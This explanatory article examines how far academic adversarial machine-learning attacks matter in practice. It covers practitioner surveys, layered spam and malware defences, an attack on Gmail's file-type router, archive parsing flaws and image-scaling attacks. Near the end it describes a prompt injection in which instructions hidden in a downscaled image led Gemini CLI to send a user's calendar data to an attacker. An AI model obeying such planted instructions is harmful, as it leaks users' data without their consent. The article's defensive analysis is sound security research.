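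The figures for queries may be too low as well. Grosse and colleagues define a third party as anyone at all, and group a company's customers with its employees. A phisher would have had to subscribe to query the commercial detector in Apruzzese's study, and so would not count as a third party. The 34.6% describes systems open to the general public, and an attacker willing to register or pay may have access to more. Participants could also report only the access they knew about. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study of mobile apps by Sun and co-workers, which found that 41% of the apps with machine learning did nothing to protect their models. Anyone who installs such an app may be able to extract the weights from it. White-box access was rare among the projects in Grosse's survey but is evidently common in some kinds of product.

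### How many queries outsiders get

The survey also asked how many queries a third party could make in total while a model was available. Grosse and colleagues compared the answers with the number of queries published attacks needed, which they took from reviews of 11 papers on black-box evasion and 40 on model stealing.

| Number of queries | Evasion papers | Model-stealing papers | Participants who allow this many |
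|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 15.6% |

The other 19.1% didn't answer. The questionnaire's lowest option was "fewer than 10", not "none", so some systems in the top row may allow a few queries.

Query access tends to be all or nothing, or close to it, while most evasion papers assume a budget in between. This is probably because few companies set query limits with attacks in mind. Some models run inside the company, where outsiders can't reach them, and others serve the public through a website or an app, where a strict limit would annoy customers. In Grosse's data, the number of queries allowed did not correlate significantly with company size or with the participant's knowledge of security. The team suggests that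 the limit may depend on the business model or the application, and suspects that researchers settled on the middle range because they were trying to reduce query counts.

The mismatch is smaller than the table suggests, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million. Adding up the rows from the bottom gives the share of participants whose systems an attack could reach. An attack that needs 1,000 queries could reach the 24% who allow at least that many. Cutting the requirement to 100 queries raises the share only to 29%, and an attack that needs just a few queries could reach up to 44%.

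McFadden's program for disguising Android malware is in that range, averaging 7.4 queries per app. Even a lifetime limit of 100 queries would be enough for about 13 apps. A limit that low would hamper a criminal who needs a thousand working variants much more than one who needs a single file. It would also have to apply to all users combined, since an attacker could get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts.

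### What researchers tested

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, from the four main security conferences of 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 63% used images, 89% tested only neural networks, and 80% ran their experiments on benchmarks, which are standard public datasets. Only a fifth considered a real ML system.

More than half of Grosse's participants worked with inputs of at most 1,000 features, while a tiny colour picture from the CIFAR-10 benchmark has 3,072. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that companies have long kept data in tables and don't necessarily use neural networks to analyse it. A random forest, like the one Aghakhani's team trained on packed malware, gives an attacker no useful gradient because its score changes in jumps.

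Benchmarks are useful because they let one team check another's results. Grosse and colleagues also found that several popular ones, including a set of handwritten digits and the Drebin collection of Android apps, are about the same size as the datasets that companies use. They saw a gap mainly in datasets with few features and very many examples, which companies often use but researchers have hardly studied.

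The 88 papers date from before the spread of chatbots, and the balance of topics has probably changed since. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, used a later list of 359 papers on AI security and safety from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024. They sorted the papers by type of vulnerability, so their results don't show whether neural networks and images still dominate.

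### What practitioners worry about and what they have seen

In one of the first studies of practitioners' attitudes, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Microsoft researchers Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, ten of them in cybersecurity. At each one they spoke to a machine-learning developer and to someone responsible for security, who in small organisations could be the same person. All 28 said that securing their AI systems mattered, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the top threats and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

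When Siva Kumar and colleagues asked which single attack would do the most harm, ten organisations chose poisoning, six model stealing and two adversarial examples. The researchers think poisoning may have stood out because of what Twitter users had done to Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Only five organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and 22 of the 25 that gave a usable answer about protection said they did not secure their models. Many security analysts assumed that popular libraries such as TensorFlow were already protected against these attacks, as they would expect of ordinary software from a large company.

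In 2021 Franziska Boenisch and co-workers published the study "I never thought about securing my machine learning systems". *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports that the study's 83 participants had low awareness of security overall, but that those who developed models were more aware than those who only applied them.

Lukas Bieringer and co-workers held 15 longer interviews for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) to learn how practitioners picture attacks on machine-learning models. Many practitioners did not clearly separate these attacks from ordinary security problems. Some thought the attacks were important, while others didn't know about them or weren't concerned. The researchers also learned of a few rudimentary attacks that had already happened.

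The 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, which Kathrin Grosse presented at Dagstuhl as "Why do so?", is the most informative about incidents. Of the 139 people who completed its anonymous questionnaire, 24 (17.3%) said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems. The researchers then read the descriptions of these incidents.

| What participants described | Reports |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
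| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breaches, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Other security problems, such as hijacked computing power | 4 |
| Too vague to classify, or no description | 9 |

Five reports out of 139 is 3.6%, and these are doubtful. Two of the three evasion reports were about self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In the third, job applicants had flooded a recruitment system to improve their chances. One of the two poisoning reports was vague. The other was about workers at a partner company who labelled training data, feared that automation would replace them, and stalled or sabotaged the work. None of the five descriptions suggests that anyone computed an attack.

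Half the participants thought an attack on their AI systems within a year was unlikely or very unlikely, and 17% thought it likely or very likely. Before mentioning any particular attack, Grosse's team asked an open question about the most pressing security challenges for AI systems. They counted 35 answers about ordinary security, such as access control, and 21 about attacks on machine learning. Evasion came up three times.

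Jaron Mink and co-workers interviewed 21 people for a 2023 study of why companies deploy so few defences. One reason gives the study its title, "Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy". In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), Kakkad, Chung and colleagues summarise the main obstacle as a lack of exposure to the attacks and to tools for dealing with them.

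Kakkad and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, also ran a survey, but it had only 12 participants, recruited partly at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and partly among the university's alumni. Participants with a security background were more likely to be concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a machine-learning background made no significant difference. However, the study ran six statistical tests, and the usual correction for repeated testing would remove the security result and leave only a link with experience of privacy work. Gartner's 2025 survey of 302 security leaders was much larger, but the attacks it counted were deepfakes and malicious prompts.

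Companies' rules for outside researchers are another sign of their priorities, and don't depend on what anyone says in an interview. Many companies run bug bounties, which pay people for reporting security flaws, or at least publish a policy on how to report them. Piao and colleagues studied the policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products, up to August 2025. More than a third had no way to report a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI risks at all. The policies that did so mentioned specific AI flaws 140 times in total. These are some of the types:

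| Type of flaw | Times mentioned | Times accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 |
| Prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) | 14 | 10 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 11 | 3 |
| Model extraction | 10 | 9 |
| Adversarial examples | 5 | 4 |

The few companies that mention adversarial examples usually accept reports about them. The others may not have considered the subject or may think their general rules cover it, since an attack that exposes customers' data reveals a flaw whatever technique it uses. Language models also account for much of the list, because the companies that build them were the most likely to write rules for AI.

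### Sound judgement or ignorance?

Practitioners might care little about evasion because they have judged the risk correctly. Those who called it irrelevant in the 2022 survey mostly gave sensible reasons, which are the parts of an informal threat model. Eleven said an attacker couldn't access the inputs, ten that the attack didn't fit their application, and seven that nobody would have a motive. One participant worked with podcast audio that several distributors stored, so an attacker would have had to corrupt copies at more than one of them. The claim about access is believable, because 48.1% of participants in the 2023 survey said outsiders couldn't query their model. Some people who know the attacks well also give them low priority, as Konstantin Berlin of Sophos did because of cost.

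Some participants also seemed to misunderstand the attacks. Five of the people who dismissed evasion wrote about the quality of their training data, which evasion doesn't affect. As a check, Grosse's team had also asked about an invented threat, a pattern in the training data that would delete the finished model. Participants rated it significantly less relevant than the real attacks, but some still said they were very concerned. The 40 participants who said they knew about attacks on machine learning were more concerned about each of the real attacks than the other 99, and had more protective measures in place. If knowing more makes people more concerned, some of the others were probably less concerned because they knew too little.

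But as Grosse and colleagues acknowledge, people may also learn about attacks because they are already worried about them. Courses and papers also concentrate on worst cases, so they could teach people to overrate the danger. Survey respondents rated how relevant each attack was but did not rank it against phishing or stolen passwords, so a security manager could call evasion "very relevant" and still spend nothing on it this year.

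The 2023 survey found no significant correlation between participants' knowledge of AI security and how much access outsiders had to the model or its training data, which neither explanation easily accounts for. Participants who understood the attacks may have had no say over access, or they may have judged it harmless. A better test would check whether people's concern rises with the exposure of their own systems.

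Many of these companies are probably right not to worry much, but often for reasons they haven't examined. An internal model that no outsider can query is a poor target for evasion, even if its developers have never heard of the attack. If circumstances change, for example because the company puts the model behind a public website, developers who never knew that its safety depended on restricted access may not think to check whether it is still safe.

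### Attacks that nobody noticed

A survey can count only the attacks that participants noticed. If a share $a$ of them has suffered an attack on a model, and each victim has a probability $q$ of noticing, the share who can report one is

$$r = a\,q$$

Taking Grosse's 3.6% at face value for $r$, the true share would be about 7% if victims notice half the time and 72% if they notice one time in twenty. We cannot tell from the survey which is closer to the truth. People can also overreport attacks by counting an ordinary malfunction as one, as the two doubtful reports about self-driving vehicles show.

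Grosse and colleagues tried to measure $q$ in 2023 by asking participants to rate, on a scale from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers centred on 50, with a quarter below about 25 and a quarter above about 75, much as if participants had chosen numbers at random. The researchers found the answers too uninformative to include in the analysis. Practitioners apparently have little idea whether they would notice an attack, so the absence of reports from them is limited evidence that no attacks occurred.

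Neither survey used a random sample. The 2022 participants were unpaid volunteers, some recruited from an online community for a tool that tests models against attacks. Nine people declined after seeing the questionnaire because they felt they knew too little or that the topic wasn't relevant to their work. The average practitioner is therefore probably less aware of attacks than the survey suggests. The researchers estimate a margin of error of about 6% for the 2023 survey, but that calculation assumes a random sample, and the participants came from contacts and online communities.

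### How far the surveys speak for security companies

Most participants did not work on malware or phishing detectors. Fifteen of the 139 people in the 2022 survey worked in IT security, as did about 37 of the 271 in 2023. Grosse and colleagues do not break down the access figures by industry. The 2022 participants from security companies were significantly more concerned than the others about evasion, backdoors and membership inference, but no more concerned about the other attacks.

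A hospital that uses a model to read scans can reasonably doubt that anyone would want to fool it, but an antivirus company can't, because malware authors try to get past its product every day. The usual question of whether anyone has circumvented the system is also of little use for an antivirus company, since some malware always gets through. It would be more useful to ask how many of the missed files someone had altered to fool the model, and how the company can tell.

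Attackers' access also varies between security products. Criminals can install an antivirus product on their own computers and query it as often as they like, as the operators of Scan4You did for their customers. A network intrusion detector may give outsiders no verdicts at all. These two products belong at opposite ends of the table of query limits, so an average over all industries doesn't describe either of them.

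When asked about particular attacks, two participants in the 2022 survey described problems from the day-to-day running of detection models. One participant's model got worse after a badly configured filter caused a single family of malware to flood its training data, which looked like a poisoning attack. Another ran models that identify spam and abuse in online comments, and had seen users try different wordings to find out what the models would block, then share what they learned with one another.

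## Does fooling one classifier defeat a layered defence?

Fooling one classifier is often not enough to defeat a layered defence. A spammer on Facebook or a criminal emailing malware to a Gmail user has to get past several checks. How much the extra checks help depends on whether they fail on the same inputs, and on whether one check decides which others run.

### Facebook's four layers

Apruzzese and colleagues, including David Freeman of Meta, describe a spammer who tries to post a pornographic image with text that lures people to a link. At Facebook, content classification is the last of four layers of defence, whereas research papers usually model the defence as a single classifier that examines the content and immediately shows the spammer its verdict.

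The first layer looks for automated activity, both reading and posting, including by visitors who haven't logged in. A typical query attack submits many slightly different inputs in a short time, so this layer tends to stop it before the attacker learns anything about the content classifier. A spammer could send the queries slowly or by hand, but a search that needs thousands of them would then take far longer.

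The second layer, access, checks whether the account legitimately obtained its permission to post. Most abuse comes from fake or hijacked accounts. According to *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025), generative AI can now produce profile pictures, biographies and posts realistic enough to get past traditional detection methods. An account's position in the social network is harder to fake. *Preemptive Detection of Fake Accounts on Social Networks* (2023) reports that Facebook's best detectors use combined data about the friends of a user's friends, most of whom a spammer doesn't control.

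The third layer examines activity: whom an account contacts, what mix of actions it takes and how fast. *TIES* (2020) describes a Facebook model that learns how accounts, posts, pages and groups interact over time to find fake accounts and hateful posts. A single spam post earns almost nothing, since few people buy, for example, fake sunglasses, so professional spammers have to post a lot, which makes them stand out. A patient spammer who imitates an ordinary user may get past this layer. Apruzzese and colleagues find this acceptable because such an attack takes a lot of effort for little money. That reasoning works for spam but not for an attacker who needs one particular person to click.

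Only the fourth layer, application, judges whether the content itself breaks a rule, for example on nudity, hate speech or gun sales. It contains the deep-learning models that researchers usually attack. If the first three layers work, they stop most professional spam before it reaches this layer. Ordinary posts still get through, and most of the remaining violations are small-scale ones by real users.

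Attackers who use simple tactics can still have ample resources. *Facebook Immune System*, by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes the spammers and fraudsters Facebook faced as well funded, with skilled full-time staff and worldwide networks of hijacked computers. SBS reported that an early version of the system checked more than 25 billion actions a day.

### What a blocked spammer can learn

The layers also share information. If the access layer flags an account as suspicious, but with too little confidence to block it, the activity layer can lower that account's posting limit. When a layer classifies something as malicious, a separate response layer determines whether to ban the user, remove the content, show a CAPTCHA (a test meant to stop bots) or wait. The same post may get different responses at different times. In *Predictive Response Optimization*, Wilson, Goh and colleagues use reinforcement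 learning, a form of automated trial and error, to fight abuse on social networks and adapt to attackers' changing tactics.

This makes Facebook's defence an invisible system in the sense introduced earlier. A spammer who alters an image and then loses the account can't tell whether the image, the account or the posting speed was the problem. If Facebook delays its response, the spammer will find it even harder to connect a change with its result. In a talk on Facebook's defences, Stein (2011) drew the contest as a cycle in which the attacker notices the defender's response and then changes the attack, so a delay also gives the attacker nothing to react to yet. However, the spam may stay online in the meantime.

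### Multiplying the layers

Apruzzese and colleagues don't say how much each layer stops, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose a spam post has a 20% chance of passing the account check, 10% of passing the activity check and 30% of passing the content classifier. If the three make their mistakes independently, the chance of passing all of them is the product:

$$P = p_1\,p_2\,p_3 = 0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.006$$

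Six posts in a thousand get through. Suppose the spammer finds an alteration that the content classifier always accepts. A test on that classifier alone would show a 100% success rate, but the other two layers still stop 98% of the posts. The number that get through rises from 6 to 20 in a thousand, which may be worth the effort for the spammer. Defeating the activity check instead would have raised it to 60. In general, defeating layer $i$ multiplies the attacker's success rate by $1/p_i$, so the attacker gains most by defeating the strictest layer.

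The layers also make it harder for the spammer to tell which version of the image fools the content classifier. To distinguish a 2% success rate from 0.6% by watching which posts survive, the spammer would need about a thousand posts with each version (for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level). If the spammer could see the classifier's verdicts directly, a handful of queries would be enough to distinguish a 100% pass rate from 30%.

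### When layers share a blind spot

The product is correct only if passing one layer says nothing about the chance of passing the next. In general,

$$P = P(1)\;P(2 \mid 1)\;P(3 \mid 1, 2)$$

where $P(2 \mid 1)$ is the chance that a post passes the second layer given that it has passed the first. Suppose 5% of spam posts come from long-established stolen accounts, operated by hand, with the forbidden text hidden in a picture, and that all three layers miss these posts. To keep each layer's overall rate at 20%, 10% and 30%, the other posts must pass at about 15.8%, 5.3% and 26.3%. Then

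$$P \approx 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.158 \times 0.053 \times 0.263 \approx 0.052$$

Nearly nine times as many posts get through as before, although testing each of the three layers separately would give the same results. Even the 5.2% rate applies only to the current mix of attacks. If other spammers learn which method works and can get enough stolen accounts, they will switch to it, and the success rate could approach 100%.

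Evasion contests show how quickly a search can find such a method. If each of the seven detectors in the 2021 phishing contest had missed 10% of pages independently, one page in ten million would have passed them all. Four teams got all ten of their pages past all seven. In the malware contest a year earlier, hiding each program inside another program defeated every detector. These detectors ran in parallel and returned their scores, so they were easier to defeat than a hidden sequence of layers. They also all examined the same file or page, whereas Facebook's layers examine different things and so are less likely to share a blind spot.

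*SLIFER* (2024) tests a sequence of malware checks. Known patterns filter out familiar malware, static models examine the remaining files, and an emulator runs the difficult ones in a simulated computer. The sequence was more robust to files altered to fool static models, but not because of the emulator. Adding content to a file lowered the behavioural model's score as well, even though the content didn't change what the program does. The added content moves other data around, so the running program fetches that data from different addresses.

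Crude changes may carry over from one model to another better than computed ones. In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026), white-box gradient attacks evaded detection only 0.3% of the time, which the paper attributes to a mismatch between feature spaces. Inserting sections and lists of imported functions from harmless programs got up to 50.8% of malicious files past the attacker's substitute model. This is one experiment, but it suggests that defenders looking for shared blind spots should start with crude changes.

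### After the classifier says yes

Malware that has passed a file classifier still has to run. The password stealer has to collect passwords and send them out, and security software on the computer or the network may detect either step. Analysts may also find a sample and block every file produced with the same tool, as Konstantin Berlin of Sophos expected his company to do. Such blocking threatens a mass campaign more than a single file sent to one victim, because the single file may have done its damage before anyone examines it. A phishing page likewise has to collect passwords before it appears on a blocklist or its host takes it down.

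A phishing page also has to fool a person, which studies of evasion rarely check. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) showed 470 people in the United States 15 screenshots each, seven of genuine pages and eight of phishing pages, covering 15 well-known brands. For half of the participants, the eight phishing pages were ordinary. The other half saw four that the researchers had altered to get past their own detector and four from the hundred evasive pages that Apruzzese's team had collected from real phishers. Participants rated how legitimate each page looked on a six-point scale.

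| Phishing pages | Recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Altered: new background image | 50% |
| Altered: small images at the bottom | 53% |
| Altered: password visible as the user types | 56% |
| Altered: typos in the text | 85% |
| Evasive pages by real phishers | 63% |

Only the typos and the real evasive pages made a statistically significant difference compared with ordinary phishing. Large visual changes went almost unnoticed. Three of the 89 analysed comments on pages with a new background mentioned the background, while 69 of 93 comments on pages with typos mentioned the typos. The usual academic rule that an alteration must be invisible to people therefore makes little sense for phishing pages.

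The result for real pages is harder to interpret. Yuan and colleagues had no unaltered versions of them, so the 12-point gap may mean only that these phishers were careless. The ordinary phishing pages also came from an older collection and covered more brands. About 9% of the comments on the real pages mentioned the logo, although phishers had often blurred or removed it. This is weak evidence that tampering with a logo, which works well against detectors, deters few victims.

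Even an alteration that most people notice can help a phisher. The researchers' detector caught 98% of ordinary phishing pages, and participants failed to recognise 49% of such pages. If the two are independent, an ordinary page has about a 1% chance of getting past the detector and fooling a given viewer. A page with typos fools only 15% of viewers, but it is more likely to succeed overall if more than about 7% of such pages get past the detector. The true figures are probably more favourable to phishers, because the participants knew they were looking for phishing, unlike most people reading their email. However, some participants might have done better if the screenshots had included web addresses.

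### The model that chooses the scanner

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) provides the best argument against relying on layers. With Gmail's permission, the team, most of whom worked at Google, attacked the part of Gmail that decides how to scan an attachment. Running every scanner on every file would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail first compares a file with known malware signatures, then identifies its type and sends it to a scanner for that type. One of the tools that identify file types is a neural network called Magika. If Magika misidentifies a malicious PDF, the file may never reach the PDF scanner.

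A router like this doesn't add another factor to the product. Let $r$ be the chance that it sends a malicious file to the wrong scanner, $w$ the chance that the file passes the wrong scanner, and $s$ the chance that it passes the right one:

$$P = r\,w + (1-r)\,s$$

Suppose the PDF scanner misses 5% of malicious PDFs and the wrong scanner misses 95%. If the router sends 1% of malicious PDFs to the wrong scanner, 5.9% get through. If an attacker raises the router's error rate to 90%, 86% get through, even though the PDF scanner is as good as before and the attacker never has to fool it. A flaw in the software that parses files could have a similar effect.

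Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. The attack uses the gradient to find the bytes that most affect Magika's answer, tries replacement values, keeps the best one and repeats. Changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of 1,130 test files, but some of those changes would have broken the file. The researchers then changed only bytes that a program ignores when it opens the file, such as comments in a PDF. In tests on seven common formats, changing 13 of these bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time.

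These percentages are for the router alone. The test files were a sample of all the types Magika recognises, not just malware, and a misidentified file may still not reach an inbox. To test the whole system, the researchers took a malicious PDF that popular antivirus scanners didn't detect. They altered it to fool both Magika and older file-type tools, and removed ".pdf" from its name because Gmail also uses file extensions to choose a scanner. Gmail delivered it to a second account of theirs. The file opened normally on Ubuntu Linux, but on some other systems the attacker might have to persuade the victim to restore the extension.

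The attacker is more realistic than most in the academic literature. Google had published Magika, and Gmail used the same weights, so anyone could have had white-box access by downloading it. The researchers confirmed the match by sending a few files through Gmail, and a criminal with two email accounts could have done the same. The attack was gradient-based and worked on a deployed public product. But researchers carried it out, as with the Cylance and Proofpoint attacks, and they started with malware that already evaded common scanners. The team argues that fooling the router is easier than disguising malware by other means. That may be true for someone who knows how to compute the attack, but criminals can buy the disguise from a crypting service.

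The team then found that keeping new weights secret wasn't a sufficient defence. Changing ten bytes fooled a retrained copy 35% of the time when they computed the attack on a single substitute model, but attacks computed on many substitutes at once were much more successful. Adversarial training lowered Magika's accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97% when it covered changes of up to ten bytes, and to below 90% when it covered fifteen.

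The defence they chose scrambles the bytes before the model reads them, using one round of AES encryption and a secret key. An attacker without the key can't compute which changes will matter after scrambling. Even with 512 substitute models trained on other keys, the attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Gmail now uses it. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, Google can publish the method and keep only the key secret, although a new key would presumably require a retrained model.

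The 50 bytes are less of an obstacle than they sound, because an attacker can usually free up more than a thousand near the start of a file. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the defence can fail if an attacker changes many bytes, even at random, and that someone with the key or a large query budget could still defeat it. They wanted the router to no longer be the weakest part of the system, which is a more modest goal than making it robust. Published weights no longer help attackers much, but an attacker may still succeed by crudely altering an attachment and testing it by email.

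### Which way a test on one model misleads

When other layers use different evidence and the attacker sees few verdicts, as at Facebook, an attack on a single model tends to be less dangerous than it looks. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) cites an attack that evaded two research models 97.7% and 74.4% of the time but commercial antivirus products 48.3% of the time, a rate that would still satisfy many malware authors. Extra layers may explain only part of the drop, since the products may also have better models.

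Separate tests are likely to overstate a system's security when other components depend on the model's answer. If a model mistakes a PDF for another type of file, the PDF may never reach the PDF scanner. The mistake looks harmless when the model is tested alone, and testing the scanner alone wouldn't reveal the problem either. Separate tests also miss blind spots that several layers share. A defender can find these weaknesses only by sending the same altered files through the whole system and counting how many get through and still work.

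## Can attackers bypass the model by attacking the code around it?

The researchers who got a malicious PDF through Gmail fooled the model that chooses a scanner. In other systems an attacker may not have to fool any model, because ordinary software controls what input the model receives. That software can misread a file, discard most of an image or crash. Researchers have demonstrated all three failures on widely used programs without using gradients, and most of the flaws have a definite fix. There is much less evidence that criminals exploit these flaws, and some were still open years after a fix was published.

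### From an email to a prediction

Suppose the password stealer arrives by email in a ZIP archive with a picture. The mail provider's software has to prepare each file before a model can classify it. The recipient's computer later opens the same files with different software, which can interpret them differently at every step.

| Step | What the detector does | How its view can differ from the recipient's |
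|---|---|---|
| Decode | Turns a compressed picture into pixels | It garbles a picture that the recipient's viewer shows correctly |
| Unpack | Extracts the files from an archive | It finds different contents from those the recipient's software finds |
| Parse | Splits a program into headers, code and text | It reads a packed program's wrapper, while the computer runs what is inside |
| Resize | Shrinks a picture to the size the model accepts | The model receives a picture that no person has seen |
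| Extract features | Reduces the file to a list of numbers | A harmful file and a harmless one get the same numbers |

As with altered malware, a difference helps the attacker only if the recipient's machine still runs or displays the harmful version.

### When two programs read the same archive differently

A ZIP archive describes its contents in more than one place. According to heise online's *Archive abysses*, programs traditionally read it from back to front. A record at the end points to a directory, and the directory points to a header in front of each stored file. If the directory and a header contradict each other, one program may use the directory and another the header. A mail scanner could then inspect one version of the contents while the recipient's computer extracts another.

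*My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a systematic search for such disagreements. It traces the problem to imprecision in the ZIP specification, which lets programmers interpret it differently. The team built ZipDiff, a differential fuzzer, which gives the same unusual archives to different programs and looks for differences in the results. The email providers Gmail, Coremail and Zoho paid the team rewards for its reports. The reports also led to CVE entries for the programming language Go, the office suite LibreOffice and the Java framework Spring Boot. The range of products is wide because office documents, Android apps and Java programs are ZIP archives too.

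A disagreement can look far more dangerous than it is. In March 2026, a researcher published "Zombie ZIP", a type of archive whose header misstates how the contents are stored. About a week later, around 60 of 63 antivirus products failed to detect malware hidden this way, according to Malwarebytes' *Zombie ZIP method can fool antivirus during the first scan* (2026). But Windows, 7-Zip and WinRAR reject the file as malformed. To extract the malware, an attacker needs a special program on the victim's computer, and the antivirus product can inspect that program.

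CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, issued a warning about Zombie ZIP on 9 March and withdrew it on 24 March. It explained in *Retraction of "Antivirus and Endpoint Detection and Response Archive Scanning Engines"* (2026) that the issue doesn't meet the criteria for a vulnerability. Cisco, whose ClamAV scanner couldn't read the files, had already called it a "hardening suggestion", SC Media reported. The failure of 60 scanning products is weak evidence of how many victims an attacker could reach.

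### Pictures that change when they shrink

Many image classifiers accept only one size of picture, so other software scales each picture first. VGG19, a standard classifier, takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. The simplest scaling method, nearest-neighbour, copies pixels at regular intervals and ignores the rest. If the original is 896 by 896 pixels, the method copies only one pixel in sixteen. An attacker who changes only those pixels controls everything the model receives, and a person looking at the full picture may not notice the change.

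Other researchers had published this attack in 2019. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out why it succeeds and which scaling methods are vulnerable. The share $r$ of pixels that influence the result has an upper limit:

$$r \le \frac{\sigma_h\,\sigma_v}{\beta_h\,\beta_v}$$

Here $\beta_h$ and $\beta_v$ are the factors by which the picture shrinks horizontally and vertically, and $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_v$ are the width and height of the window of pixels that the method combines at each sampling point. In the example, both factors are 4 and the window is a single pixel, so the limit is 1/16. A window two pixels wide and two pixels high raises it to a quarter. If the window grows along with the shrinking factor, the method uses every pixel, and the attacker has to change the whole picture.

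The attacker's task looks much like the standard evasion problem:

$$\min_{\Delta} \|\Delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\text{scale}(S+\Delta) - T\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

$S$ is the picture that people see, $T$ is the one the attacker wants the model to receive, and $\Delta$ is the change to $S$. A spammer would choose a forbidden picture as $S$ and a harmless one as $T$. The formula doesn't include the model $M$, so making the model robust wouldn't help. It would correctly classify $T$, which isn't the picture people see. The attacker needs to know the scaling method and the target size, but the common libraries offer only a few options, and test pictures can reveal which one a system uses.

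Quiring and colleagues prepared attacks on 600 pictures for three popular libraries (OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow) and ran the scaled results through VGG19. It predicted the attacker's chosen class nearly every time, and the lowest success rate for any scaling method was 87%. They also showed 36 people some of the full-size pictures. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, most participants missed the hidden picture when scaling shrank the image more than fivefold. With two of Pillow's methods they always noticed it, because Pillow widens its window as the picture shrinks.

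Quiring and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, area scaling, averages all the pixels and was already available in all three libraries. Attackers who knew about it could still get the answer they wanted from the model, but only by making the hidden picture plainly visible. The second rebuilds each influential pixel from its neighbours before scaling. It stopped every standard attack and restored the model's original answer at least 99.6% of the time, but changed the answer for about one unaltered picture in a hundred. It took about a tenth as long as running the model. The team calls this a rare success for a defence in adversarial machine learning, and says it was possible because scaling, unlike a deep network, is simple enough to analyse completely.

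*Decamouflage* (2020) argues that these remedies don't fit existing scaling methods and can degrade the picture, so it proposes detecting the attacks instead. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), Quiring, Müller and Rieck reported that they could reliably detect attacks that replace the whole picture, even when the attacker adapts.

### Hidden instructions for AI assistants

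Five years after the remedies appeared, the same weakness turned up in products built on language models. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes images that look harmless at full size but show written instructions when a product shrinks them. The security company's attack worked on Google Assistant, several interfaces to Google's Gemini models, and Genspark, another AI service.

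In one demonstration, a user gave such a picture to Gemini CLI, a command-line tool. The hidden text caused the tool to send entries from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address through Zapier, a service that connects applications. The user saw no permission request because the default settings for the Zapier connection approved every action automatically. The tool also showed no preview of the picture. Vertex AI Studio, Google's platform for developers, displayed the picture at full size, so the user did not see the version the model received.

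The attack didn't use the models' gradients, but Trail of Bits still had to identify each product's scaling method with test patterns and then calculate the pixel changes. The attack also depended on a weakness in the model, which followed instructions it found in a picture. Safer scaling would make those instructions visible to the user, but the model could still follow them. Trail of Bits therefore considers the strongest defence to be preventing text in an input from starting a sensitive action without the user's confirmation.

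### Bugs in machine-learning libraries

Some attacks rely on programming errors. In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs that would change a model's answer without anyone noticing. They began with a photograph in which OpenCV correctly found a face, then used a fuzzer to alter the file repeatedly and select versions in which OpenCV no longer found one. After 10.1 million variants, they had a valid picture that Google Photos displayed correctly but OpenCV rendered wrongly, so the face detector missed the face. The search succeeded in all five trials. The researchers could make all these attempts on their own computers, and the finished picture worked the first time, whatever the model had learned.

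Another bug, in Malheur, gave an attacker more power than an adversarial example does. Malheur groups malware samples by behaviour so that analysts can recognise families. A single corrupted archive could overwrite the features of samples that other people had submitted, and so disrupt how Malheur grouped them. The team demonstrated this with a standard memory protection switched off, so a real attacker would first have needed a way around it. In all, they found seven bugs in four programs and could exploit six of the bugs.

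Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, examined three frameworks for building neural networks: Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch. The frameworks had between 127,000 and 887,000 lines of code and relied on dozens of outside packages. The researchers listed 15 flaws with CVE entries, 11 of them in OpenCV, which Caffe and Torch used to read images. Most could crash or hang a program, but one let the researchers take control of a computer running a sample image classifier by having it open a malformed image, so an attacker using this flaw would not need to deceive the classifier.

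Stevens and colleagues report that OpenCV's maintainers acknowledged three of their vulnerabilities, but Xiao and colleagues contradict this, writing that the developers had confirmed none of them.

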